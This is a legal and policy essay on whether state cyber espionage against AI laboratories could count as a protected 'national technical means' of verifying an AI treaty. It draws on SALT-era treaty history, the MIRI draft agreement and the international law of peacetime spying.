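# Cyber intrusion and espionage as a means of verifying AI treaties

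## How arms treaties are checked, and what an AI agreement would need to check

A state could check whether a rival is keeping an arms control agreement by secretly entering the rival's computers. This method matters most for artificial intelligence (AI), because the activity that an AI agreement would restrict takes place inside computers. The legal case for it relies on wording that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have used in their main nuclear arms treaties since 1972. Each party may monitor the other with its own "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites and equipment for collecting signals, as long as it does so consistently with international law, and the other party promises not to interfere. The treaties do not list what counts as a national technical means. If a future AI agreement repeated this wording, a government that had hacked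 into a foreign AI laboratory could argue that the intrusion was one of these means, and that the laboratory's government had promised not to interfere with it.

### Verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it. Few governments will give up a weapon on a rival's word, but they do not usually insist on catching every breach. The working standard in nuclear arms control has been that a party should detect any violation large enough to matter, early enough to respond. A limit on missile silos is fairly easy to verify to that standard because a silo takes months to dig and cannot be moved.

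A state can collect evidence by unilateral or cooperative means. Unilateral means work without the rival's help, such as satellites that take photographs, radars that track missile tests, and ships that record radio signals at sea. Cooperative means need the inspected state's consent and usually its help, such as handing over data, announcing movements in advance, or letting inspectors in. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant and Soviet inspectors beside an American one. Inspectors get much closer than a satellite does, but the host knows when they are coming and where they may go. Most nuclear treaties since the 1980s have combined unilateral and cooperative means.

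A state can use national technical means (NTM), such as satellites, without the other side's permission, but the state being observed has accepted two treaty duties. A non-interference clause forbids it to obstruct the other side's NTM when they operate lawfully, for example by blinding a satellite with a laser. An anti-concealment clause forbids it to deliberately hide treaty-limited activity, for example by covering its silos to block the cameras' view.

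Any method of collecting information can therefore stand in one of three legal positions:

- **Prohibited.** The method is unlawful. When an American U-2 aircraft photographed the Soviet Union in 1960, it flew through Soviet airspace without permission, and Soviet forces shot it down.
- **Tolerated.** Other states do not treat the method as a breach, but they may block it. A navy that knows a foreign ship is listening to its radio traffic from international waters can encrypt the traffic or stop transmitting.
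- **Protected.** The target has promised not to obstruct the method. Satellite photography under the 1972 treaties is the standard case.

Arguments about hacking tend to confuse toleration with protection. Governments spy on each other's networks, expect the same in return and seldom make a legal case of it, which shows at most that they tolerate hacking. A government that tolerates hacking can still expel a foreign intruder it finds and fix the vulnerability. Protection would take those remedies away, so anyone who claims that hacking is protected needs much stronger support than the fact that governments commonly do it.

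### What there is to limit

Proposals for AI agreements target chips, training runs and research. The chips are the specialized processors that AI developers buy by the thousand. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model, and it is measured in total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Research is the search for better algorithms and chips, either of which lets a developer get more out of the same amount of computation.

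A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as an extinction risk, covers all of them and includes full articles and commentary. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia data center chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limits are strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, would have been illegal, since it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimates that Scher and colleagues use.

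An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 percent of that, so sixteen chips would perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster of permitted size poses little threat under present methods. A data center with 10,000 such chips would reach the upper threshold in about three days, which makes the limits hard to check.

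A data center can violate an AI agreement without any visible change to the building. Satellite images show its halls, cooling equipment and electrical substation. Heat signatures and grid records allow a rough estimate of the power it draws, which analysts can use to estimate how many chips are inside. None of this shows what the chips are computing. The same chips, at broadly similar power, can train a forbidden model or run an old one to answer customers' questions, which is called inference. Scher and colleagues treat the distinction between training and inference as the starting point of chip monitoring, and they expect that inspectors will at first need ongoing physical access to the chips to tell the two apart reliably.

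Finding the chips is the easier part of verification, though it could get harder. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring and informants to locate existing chips. They also propose banning research into more efficient chips, partly because a data center that uses less electricity for the same work is easier to hide.

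Research leaves the fewest traces of any activity the draft agreement would restrict. The draft limits work on training methods that would greatly raise capabilities or cut the computation required, on ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest checking compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a small enough number to make the scheme at least conceivable. They think a determined intelligence community would probably notice a large secret effort, but concede that an unconventional line of research might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware, which could make it harder to detect.

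A computing cluster normally keeps records of which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. Its operators also keep the code and the finished model. Satellites cannot collect this evidence, but it already exists in digital form on machines connected in some way to the outside world. A state that doubts its rival's compliance and cannot get inspectors admitted has an obvious reason to try to break into those machines and read it.

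### Article X of the MIRI draft

The draft's tenth article covers how parties gather and share information. Its language on national technical means comes almost word for word from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each party agrees to use the means at its disposal consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law". It also agrees not to interfere with other parties' means that are used this way, and not to impede them by deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues note that the INF Treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and New START contain similar language.

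Unlike the ABM Treaty, Article X also provides for parties to carry out monitoring, inspections and verification with their own capabilities, "including intelligence community resources", and to give their findings to a technical body set up by the coalition. The United States and China also each run an independent verification effort that builds on their existing intelligence capabilities, and the technical body must share all its information with both countries.

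Article X does not mention hacking, and its commentary does not settle whether those resources include hackers. In explaining the borrowed treaty language, Scher and colleagues describe national technical means as "satellite imagery, signals collection, and other remote sensing". Their notes on intelligence gathering refer to "a range" of state activities that would supplement the technical body's monitoring, but do not list them. Scher and colleagues add that the article does not require parties to spy, since every party would have reason enough to do so anyway.

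The article's phrase "intelligence community resources" is broad enough that it could be read to include hacking. Both countries' intelligence services run large hacking operations, and it would be odd for a clause that builds on their existing capabilities to exclude them. "Signals collection" is also open to a broad reading. It clearly covers intercepting radio transmissions, and some would stretch it to include copying files from a server.

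The narrower reading seems somewhat better supported by the text. The promise not to interfere covers national technical means, not intelligence resources in general, so a party could be free to use its hackers without the other side having to tolerate them. Every example in the gloss is a way of collecting information from a distance. Article XII, on what parties may do as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence, explicitly lists "cyber operations to sabotage AI development", so the drafters had hacking in mind and named it where they wanted it. But Article XII is about disabling systems rather than monitoring them, so the drafters may simply not have considered whether Article X covers hacking.

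Scher and colleagues do not think national technical means would be enough, because states may have no feasible way to collect intelligence on some efforts, such as those inside military facilities. They propose protection and asylum for whistleblowers, partly to fill this gap. They also propose challenge inspections, modeled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each party would face at most 20 of these a year, and each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. This appears to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. A government whose request was blocked would have more reason to use cyber espionage instead.

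### Where diplomacy stands

No government has adopted the draft or anything close to it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on far less. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to a statement by China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. The American statement, which used the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", said the round would take place "by November 2026".

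Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel include no verification or enforcement and are not arms control. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals slightly less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

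It is unclear whether the November exchange happened. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models. A week later the talks were still pending, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents met on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports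 his remarks, does not mention a session of the dialogue. No public account of one seems to have appeared by early December, though officials may have met without announcing it.

The mood in Shenzhen did not suggest that binding limits were near. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up the two presidents' positions. An agreement with an Article X is hypothetical for now, but the hacking is real, and it would be better to know what the old treaty language implies before a negotiator copies it into a new text.

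### Five test cases

"Hacking" covers operations that differ greatly in their legal status and in the information they yield. Suppose two rival states have joined an agreement like the MIRI draft, and one suspects that a laboratory in the other has trained a model above the upper threshold. The suspecting state's intelligence service might try any of the following.

1. **Interception.** The service records the laboratory's data traffic at a point outside the rival's territory. It enters nobody's computer.
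2. **Log.** Working remotely, the service enters a cluster that the laboratory owns, on the rival's territory, and copies the job and power records: what ran, on how many chips, for how long and with how much electricity. It takes nothing else.
3. **Cloud.** The laboratory has rented its chips from a commercial cloud provider with a data center in a third country. The service copies the same records from there.
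4. **Weights.** The service copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, together with the training code.
5. **On-site.** An agent inside the laboratory's building attaches a device to the equipment, and the device passes information out.

In each case the service only wants information. Copying information without altering or disabling the system is cyber espionage, while damaging the system or its data would be cyber sabotage. The on-site case is the closest to sabotage, because someone has physically added something to the machine.

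The log case is the one that a defender of intrusion should most like to argue. It takes little, and what it takes bears directly on the treaty limit. Multiply the number of chips by the running time and by the operations each chip performs per second, and the result is an estimate of the training run's size. A record of 10,000 H100s busy on one job for three days would put that job at about 10^24 FLOP. (Whether anyone should believe the record is another matter.)

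The cloud case involves the same records but affects different parties: a government that has no part in the dispute, a company that rents out machines, and that company's other customers. The case is realistic. AsiaOne reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

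Copying a model's weights to verify an agreement is hard to tell from theft. The weights might show what the laboratory built, but whoever copies them also has the model, and may have gained the capability the agreement was meant to withhold. Interception and on-site operations are at opposite ends of the range of methods. Interception is the most like the signals collection that states have long accepted, and it is not strictly an intrusion, so it serves as a baseline. An on-site operation needs a human spy on foreign soil, and it is doubtful whether a spy with a device counts as a *technical* means.

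### The argument for protection

The case for treating intrusion as protected verification can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Under an agreement with the SALT wording, no party may obstruct national technical means that another party uses lawfully.
2. Cyber intrusion to check compliance is a national technical means.
3. Cyber intrusion to check compliance is lawful under international law.
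4. So no party may obstruct cyber intrusion to check compliance.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises, and which one they reject affects the legal status of intrusion. If intrusion is lawful but too unlike a satellite to count as a national technical means, it is merely tolerated, and the rival may lock the intruder out. If it does count as a technical means but violates the rival's sovereignty, it is prohibited, and the non-interference clause doesn't protect it because that clause covers only lawful use. The answer may also depend on the method, with interception protected even if the on-site operation is not.

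The treaty wording protects only means that are already consistent with international law, so a state cannot cite the clause to show that its hacking was legal. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act lawful, but the phrase "intelligence community resources" seems too general to establish that the parties consented to being hacked. A state that meant to open its laboratories' servers to a rival's intelligence service would presumably say so and specify which servers. Even if the phrase did establish consent, it would do so only for the parties, so hacking cloud servers in a country outside the agreement would still lack that country's consent.

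## What the SALT phrase on international law protected and left out

Whether hacking can count as a "national technical means" depends on what that term covers, and nobody has defined it. American and Soviet negotiators put it into the two SALT I agreements of May 1972. These were the ABM Treaty, which limited defenses against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for offensive ones. Both governments had satellites in mind, though neither discussed its satellites in public. Most of the evidence on how they chose the wording comes from declassified American papers, so Soviet intentions are known mainly from what American officials reported.

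### The wording of 1972

The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history of the negotiations, gives the text of the ABM Treaty's Article XII. Paragraph 1 requires each party to use the national technical means "at its disposal" to assure itself of compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Paragraph 2 prohibits interference with the other party's means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". Paragraph 3 prohibits deliberate concealment that impedes verification, but doesn't require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. Article V of the Interim Agreement, as printed in *SALT I* (1972), contains the same three paragraphs except for the agreement's name.

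The cross-reference in paragraph 2 matters most for hacking. It limits the promise not to interfere to means that meet two conditions in paragraph 1. The means must be used to check compliance with the treaty, and the party must use them lawfully. If a collection method fails either condition, the target may obstruct it without breaking the promise.

Harris drew conclusions from both conditions in *Breakout*, a classified draft that the RAND Corporation prepared around 1976 for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and that did not go through RAND's usual review. Harris argued that the Soviet Union had virtually no legal duty to leave an American satellite alone while the satellite was collecting intelligence unrelated to the treaty limits, such as targets for an attack. He worried about this because the United States had begun to use reconnaissance satellites to support military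 commanders, and the same satellite might photograph a treaty-limited silo and a battlefield on the same day.

The same difficulty is worse when a hacker is inside a laboratory's network. A hacker who copies only the job and power records, as in the log case, can say that every file bears on the treaty limit, but the laboratory cannot confirm that the hacker took nothing else. In the weights case, the purpose condition is hard to meet at all, because the copied model is valuable whether or not it proves a violation.

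Paragraph 3, which bans concealment, does not refer back to paragraph 1, so someone defending intrusion might argue that it forbids hiding even from unlawful means of verification. This argument seems strained, because paragraph 1 obliges each party to use its means lawfully, and it is hard to believe that the negotiators wanted to make a party leave itself open to a method that the same article forbids.

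### What the two governments meant to protect

American guidance on the term "national means of verification" predates the talks. According to undated notes in the Department of the Air Force's *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, the State Department and ACDA circulated a paper in September 1968 that would let delegates use the phrase "information-gathering satellites" when discussing the term. An interagency committee approved the paper in May 1969. It called satellites the only feasible way to monitor a strategic arms limit, and it authorized the delegation to tell the Soviets that national means *included* them. American officials were to tell NATO allies that the term referred *primarily* to satellites. Both words leave room for other methods, but the notes do not name any.

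The Soviets seem to have had much the same thing in mind. The Space Review quotes American accounts of informal discussions in late 1970 that mention a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability" and an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with national means. In 1974 a Soviet specialist, G. A. Trofimenko, wrote in the journal of Moscow's USA Institute that verification by national means would be done mainly by satellite, "but also by other technical observation systems" (quoted in Harris). This is the broadest Soviet interpretation in the American papers, and it still refers to observation.

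In an internal paper dated June 17, 1970, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American spy satellites, wrote that the United States did not count "classical intelligence collection operations" as national means. The NRO also described "tacit acceptance" of satellites, which is acceptance that states show by their conduct without putting it on record. The paper is good evidence that some American officials separated verification from spying during the talks, but there is no sign that the Soviets saw it or that other agencies had to follow it, so it is not evidence of what the parties agreed. The NRO also had an interest in the distinction, because its satellites were safer if they looked less like espionage.

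The most authoritative example of what the non-interference clause ruled out came after the signing, in President Nixon's message sending the agreements to Congress. The example was tampering with "a satellite in orbit" that the other side was using to check the treaty. Helms (1972), then Director of Central Intelligence, noted in *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements* that this was the only place where the official papers went beyond the bare phrase. He was writing to remind the agencies that they must not elaborate on the phrase.

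All of this is evidence that the phrase protected satellites, but little of it bears on other means of verification. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, wrote in March 1972 that the negotiators had not specifically discussed what national means consisted of, or which international law was "generally recognized". Any claim about what the parties agreed on beyond satellites is therefore an inference.

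### The statement Washington dropped

Coyle was describing a dispute over whether to close that gap. His memorandum, the National Reconnaissance Office's *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972), records that the Americans had planned to read an interpretive statement into the negotiating record. The statement would have repeated the draft treaty's language on national technical means and added that the obligation "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures". In effect, it would have certified each side's existing practices as lawful. Working-level Soviet officials had agreed to stay silent when the Americans introduced it.

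On February 2, 1972, two days before the Vienna round ended, the Soviets changed their position. If the Americans made the statement, the Soviets would reply that the article was adequate as it stood and that each side should use its means in accordance with international law. They would add that no clarification was needed if American practices were legal. The Soviets were declining to give a blanket endorsement to practices that nobody had listed, not objecting to satellites.

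The American agencies disagreed about what to do next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, though they would settle for a unilateral one if the Soviets kept quiet. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal statement on the record. ACDA, the State Department and the CIA wanted no statement on legality. Coyle does not give their reasons, but a plausible one is that asking for approval of current practices could lead to questions about what those practices were.

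The same agencies had been arguing over how formal any interpretation should be. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972), in *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February*, told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs wanted both sides to initial the interpretations, while others thought a statement in a plenary session would be enough.

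Nixon settled the matter on March 23. In instructions published by the Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*, he told the delegation not to make the proposed statement on national means, and to propose an initialed summary record of the interpretations the two sides did agree on. The Americans therefore expected to have a formal record of shared understandings, but chose not to seek an understanding on this point.

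Paragraph 3 lets each side keep its current practices for building and overhauling missiles, even if changing them would make the missiles easier to see, but nothing in the text similarly protects current monitoring practices. If the American statement had gone into the record unopposed, a government could have argued that the parties accepted every collection method in use in 1972 as lawful, including some they would never have admitted to. Without that record, each method must be judged separately under international law.

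Coyle reported speculation in Washington that, without an interpretive statement, the Soviets might one day challenge American satellites or American ground stations in third countries. Scoville (1974), a former CIA deputy director, wrote in *The Role of Technology in Covert Intelligence Collection* that the United States had many such stations in Turkey, opposite the part of the Soviet Union where much of its missile testing took place. He added that a large American radar in Turkey tracked Soviet launches, and he knew of no official Soviet protest to Turkey over it. He treated such radars as among the means that both governments had endorsed in 1972.

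Turkey had consented to the stations, and their staff did not have to enter Soviet territory. If officials still worried that the treaty left the stations unprotected, cloud intrusion has a much weaker claim to protection, because the intruder enters machines in a third country whose government has not consented.

### Where the collector stood

Cold War collection methods used similar equipment in very different places, and their legal status depended mostly on the place. Scoville contrasts an electronic receiver on a ship far out in international waters with one planted secretly inside a Soviet missile test center.

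| Method | Where the collection happened | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Orbit | The clearest case of protection, though Soviet writers had an objection in reserve |
| Ships and aircraft | International waters and the airspace above them | Lawful, with a good claim to protection when they checked treaty limits |
| Ground stations in third countries | A host's territory, with its consent | Probably the same, though Washington feared a challenge |
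| U-2 flights | The target's airspace, without consent | Prohibited |
| Interception from embassies | The target's territory, inside diplomatic premises | Doubtful, and open to blocking |
| Agents and planted devices | The target's territory | Crimes under the target's law, with no known claim to protection |

Lawful collection could still be dangerous. In 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American ship gathering electronic intelligence, in what Scoville describes as international waters. For submarines, too, legality depended on distance from the coast. Harris cites a press report that American submarines had monitored Soviet weapons tests from inside Soviet territorial waters, where the law of the sea does not allow foreign vessels to spy. The submarines could have listened lawfully from a few miles further out.

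Embassies are an awkward case because the people collecting intelligence are in the country with permission. Around 1970, American staff in Moscow used technical equipment to intercept radiotelephone calls from Soviet leaders' cars, without entering anyone's system. But permission to be in a country doesn't cover every kind of collection, because the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations requires diplomats to respect the host's laws and lets them find out about conditions there only by "lawful means".

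The U-2 is the strongest precedent against a right to enter in order to verify. The aircraft collected intelligence by purely technical means, with a camera and no weapons, and its most important task was to look for the missile launchers that arms control would later limit. By Scoville's estimate, it made about thirty flights over the Soviet Union between 1956 and May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. A state has sovereignty over the air above its territory, and the Soviet government had not consented to the flights. The United States defended them as necessary for its security but did not claim a legal right to make them. The UN Security Council rejected a Soviet resolution condemning the flights as aggression, but the vote did not make them lawful, because an overflight can violate sovereignty without being an act of aggression.

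Two months later the Soviets shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane near their Arctic coast. This time the United States insisted that the plane had stayed over international waters, and the Soviets replied that it had crossed into their airspace. Scoville writes that the crew later admitted they had been over Soviet territory. Neither government suggested that the plane's purpose could excuse entering Soviet airspace.

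The Soviets could track the U-2 on radar from the start, but Scoville writes that they did not protest publicly because they did not want to admit that they could not stop it. Their silence did not mean that they accepted the flights as legal, as became clear when they shot one down in May 1960. A government that says nothing about a foreign hacker in its networks may have similar reasons.

Satellites avoided the U-2's problem because they fly above sovereign airspace. When the Soviet Union launched the first one in October 1957, it asked no country for permission to pass overhead, and no country objected. The Soviets did not object when the United States launched its own in 1958. Scoville regards this as the first step toward a customary right of free access to space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 confirmed that no state can claim sovereignty there.

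The Soviets did not at first accept that spying from orbit was lawful. In October 1960, two months after the first successful American reconnaissance satellite, the Soviet writer G. Zhukov argued in the magazine *International Affairs* that it was illegal. He relied on Article 36 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which lets a state restrict photography from aircraft over its territory. This was a weak basis, since a satellite is not an aircraft and the Soviet Union had not joined the convention. Soviet diplomats also tried and failed to have the United Nations outlaw space espionage. But the UN's 1963 declaration on space requires states to explore and use space "in accordance with international law", so a government that regarded space espionage as illegal could accept the declaration without giving up its view.

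Harris's draft argues that the Soviets could have used this history to get around the SALT promise. They distinguished lawful "observation" from unlawful "espionage", and the SALT wording protects only lawful means, so they could have declared at a convenient moment that a certain American satellite was spying and that the promise did not cover it. Harris considers the reply that some fourteen years of undisturbed satellite photography had created a customary rule, but rejects it because the Soviets had never agreed to espionage from space. He also asks at what resolution observation would become espionage, given that the best American photographs showed details of about half a foot and American intelligence estimated three feet for the best Soviet ones.

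Harris was looking for worst cases, and this probably understates how secure satellites were by then. The Soviets were running their own, had stopped openly opposing them, and had signed two agreements that could not work without them. Still, the legal point is sound, because the treaty assumed that satellites were lawful but did not make them so. A party that disputed the assumption could also dispute the protection.

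### From the INF Treaty to the test ban

Later treaties kept the phrase, including the INF Treaty of 1987 (Article XII), START I of 1991 (Article IX) and New START of 2010 (Article X). A multilateral 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe extended it to "multinational" as well as national means.

When negotiators wanted more than distant observation could provide, they wrote separate provisions for it. The INF Treaty let each side ask the other to open the roofs of certain missile shelters and display the missiles to satellites. START I required each side to broadcast the measurements its missiles sent back during flight tests, and generally banned encrypting them. The United States had intercepted these signals from outside Soviet territory for decades, but it evidently did not think the general phrase was enough to keep them readable.

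The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the only one of these texts that China helped to negotiate. Like the earlier treaties, it lets a party use national technical means that comply with international law, but it adds that this law includes "respect for the sovereignty of States". According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some states had argued that national technical means should not be authorized at all, because the few countries with advanced systems would use them in a discriminatory way. When the United States insisted on allowing them, a number of these states proposed the reference to sovereignty.

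The negotiators also argued over on-site inspections. The treaty set up an international network of seismic and other sensors, and China objected to letting a state base an inspection request on its own intelligence as well as the network's data. Despite China's objection, the treaty allows a request to rest on the network's data, on national technical means, or on both. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Sha Zukang, listed this among his country's disappointments with the final text.

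China returned to the subject in a declaration when it signed the treaty in September 1996. It endorsed verification under the treaty's provisions but firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe China's sovereignty and harm its legitimate security interests in violation of international law.

A declaration of this kind does not bind the other parties, and the treaty has not entered into force. China's wording is also slightly ambiguous, since it can be read as condemning all espionage or only espionage that breaks some other rule. But it describes espionage as an abuse of verification, which is close to the opposite of protecting it as a form of verification. Any serious AI agreement would need China's signature, and a Chinese negotiator could cite this declaration against an American who claimed that the SALT phrase covered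 hacking.

According to the American analysis, the added words changed nothing, because respect for sovereignty was already a generally recognized principle of international law. If so, the 1972 wording already included that condition. The MIRI draft omits the added words, but an American government that stood by this analysis could not argue that the omission gives hackers more freedom. Whether remote hacking violates sovereignty is a separate and much disputed question.

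Some of the American analysis helps the case for hacking. It describes national technical means as a "broad range" of ways to collect relevant information and expressly states that its list of examples is incomplete. The examples are less helpful, because they are satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations, including nationally owned sensors like those in the international network.

### Is hacking a technical means?

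The best argument for counting cyber intrusion as a "national technical means" starts from the negotiators' decision to leave the term open. They referred to the means at each party's "disposal" rather than to satellites, and those means would obviously change as technology improved. Nobody thought the treaties needed amending when satellites began to transmit digital images instead of dropping canisters of film.

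International courts sometimes read open terms in this way. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that an 1858 treaty giving Costa Rica the right to navigate a river for purposes of "commerce" covers tourist boats. The court reasoned that parties that use a generic term in a treaty of indefinite duration can expect its meaning to change. On this view, "technical means" in a treaty about computing would include ways of collecting evidence from computers, because a reading that allowed only photographs of a building's exterior would defeat the purpose of the clause.

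The history of satellites gives the argument some support. In 1960 the Soviets called reconnaissance from orbit illegal espionage, but by 1972 they had promised not to interfere with it. Hacking may follow the same course. The United States and China both hack on a large scale, and each knows that the other does. If they made an agreement that both wanted to verify, they might come to accept hacking openly.

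Satellites won acceptance without entering any state's territory. Critics dropped their claim that observation from orbit was unlawful, but no state had to give up control over its land or airspace. The U-2 took similar photographs for a similar purpose by flying through other states' airspace, and the 1972 agreements did not legalize those flights. If a remote intrusion resembles a U-2 flight more than satellite observation, the precedent weighs against treating it as a protected means of verification.

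The original purpose of "national technical means" also counts against reading the term to include hacking. In 1972 the two governments agreed to verify SALT I with their own equipment instead of on-site inspections, so neither had to let foreigners in. Reading the term as permission for foreigners to enter a country's computers would reverse that bargain. The MIRI draft does provide for inspectors, but its rules for them make the broad reading less likely. Access to a suspected site has a separate procedure, with a quota and a vote, which a state would hardly need if the general clause already let it hack its way in.

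The word "technical" doesn't show that the treaties protected hacking. Hacking is technical in the everyday sense, but so is a microphone in a wall or a receiver hidden in a missile test center. In the treaties, the word seems to have meant only instruments that record from a distance what the target emits or leaves exposed. That would exclude hacking into a password-protected server, because the files on it are neither emitted nor left exposed.

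The Costa Rican case also doesn't help much with a treaty that does not exist yet. The court had to decide how a term written in the 1850s applied to conditions its drafters could not foresee. Negotiators of an AI agreement would already know about hacking, and would be choosing a phrase that had been in use for more than fifty years. If they repeated it without comment, it would be natural to assume that they wanted its established meaning.

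Hacking is probably not a national technical means in the SALT sense, though the text does not rule it out. Of the five test cases, interception has a good claim to qualify, since the collector stays outside the rival's territory and enters no computer. The on-site case almost certainly fails, because it depends on an agent and a planted device. The log, cloud and weights cases all require the intelligence service to break into a machine, and there is no sign in the record from 1968 to 1996 that the parties thought they were protecting that. The weights case is weaker still because of its purpose. If the other side agreed, negotiators could change this result by adding a sentence saying that national technical means include remote access to specified computer systems.

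## Whether peacetime spying is lawful

The SALT wording protects only means of verification that a state uses lawfully, so anyone who argues that it protects hacking has to show that the hacking is legal. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether ordinary spying is legal, and most claims about the legality of hacking draw on that older debate.

No treaty directly addresses peacetime espionage, apparently because governments prefer not to discuss it. In 1973, during negotiations on the law of the sea, Fiji proposed that a foreign ship's passage through coastal waters should not count as innocent if the ship committed "any act of espionage". The final text refers instead to collecting information. *Out of the Legal Wilderness* (Navarrete and Buchan, 2019) describes this as part of a "policy of silence", in which states regulate what spies do without mentioning spying.

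The U-2 affair started the modern debate. *Essays on Espionage and International Law* (Stanger and Wright, 1962) collected papers that lawyers prepared for a meeting held the year after the Soviets shot the aircraft down. The contributors disagreed. According to *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020), Julius Stone saw a system of "reciprocally tolerated espionage", while Quincy Wright considered espionage a form of illegal intervention. Richard Falk called it "tolerated but illegal" and doubted that debating its legality in traditional terms was useful. Opinion has not converged much since. In 2006, Simon Chesterman placed intelligence work in a "legal penumbra".

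### The absence of a ban

The permissive argument is that states may spy in peacetime because they may do whatever international law does not forbid, and no rule forbids such spying.

Lawyers call the first premise the *Lotus* principle, after a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey had prosecuted the French officer on watch. The court held that Turkey could prosecute him without a rule permitting it, because no rule prohibited it.

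Governments have sometimes endorsed the view that international law does not prohibit peacetime spying. During the Security Council's debate on the U-2 in May 1960, the French delegate said there were no rules of international law on gathering intelligence in peacetime. More recently, Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that customary law contains "no per se prohibition" on such activities. Sander (2019) points out in *The Sound of Silence* that Egan's statement does not reveal how the United States judges the individual acts that make up an intelligence operation.

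The argument that spying is lawful because no rule forbids it is weakest when the spying takes place inside another country. No law forbids fetching a book, but that does not excuse breaking into a house to fetch one. Under the *Lotus* judgment, the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some other rule permits it. A government that spies inside another country therefore has to find a rule permitting it, whereas for spying at home, at sea or in orbit, the objector has to find a rule prohibiting it.

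### Spying that breaks another rule

Wright judged spying by the act instead of the purpose. On this view, a state that breaches a rule of international law acts unlawfully unless an exception excuses it. Many methods of spying breach such a rule, so they are unlawful even though no rule mentions espionage. Wright applied this reasoning to any case in which one state's agents enter another's territory and break its local law.

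Navarrete and Buchan identify three bodies of law that spies commonly breach. Sending an agent or an aircraft into another state without consent violates its territorial sovereignty. A ship has no right of innocent passage through a coastal state's territorial sea if it collects information to the prejudice of that state's security. Diplomatic law makes embassies, their archives and their official correspondence inviolable, so bugging an embassy is unlawful even for the host government. Satellites and listening posts outside the target's territory generally breach none of these rules.

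Courts have applied the same reasoning. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that unauthorized American flights over Nicaragua, including reconnaissance flights, infringed Nicaragua's sovereignty. In 2008 Canada's Federal Court refused the country's intelligence service a warrant for surveillance abroad, because the planned activities would "clearly impinge upon" the principles of sovereign equality and non-intervention.

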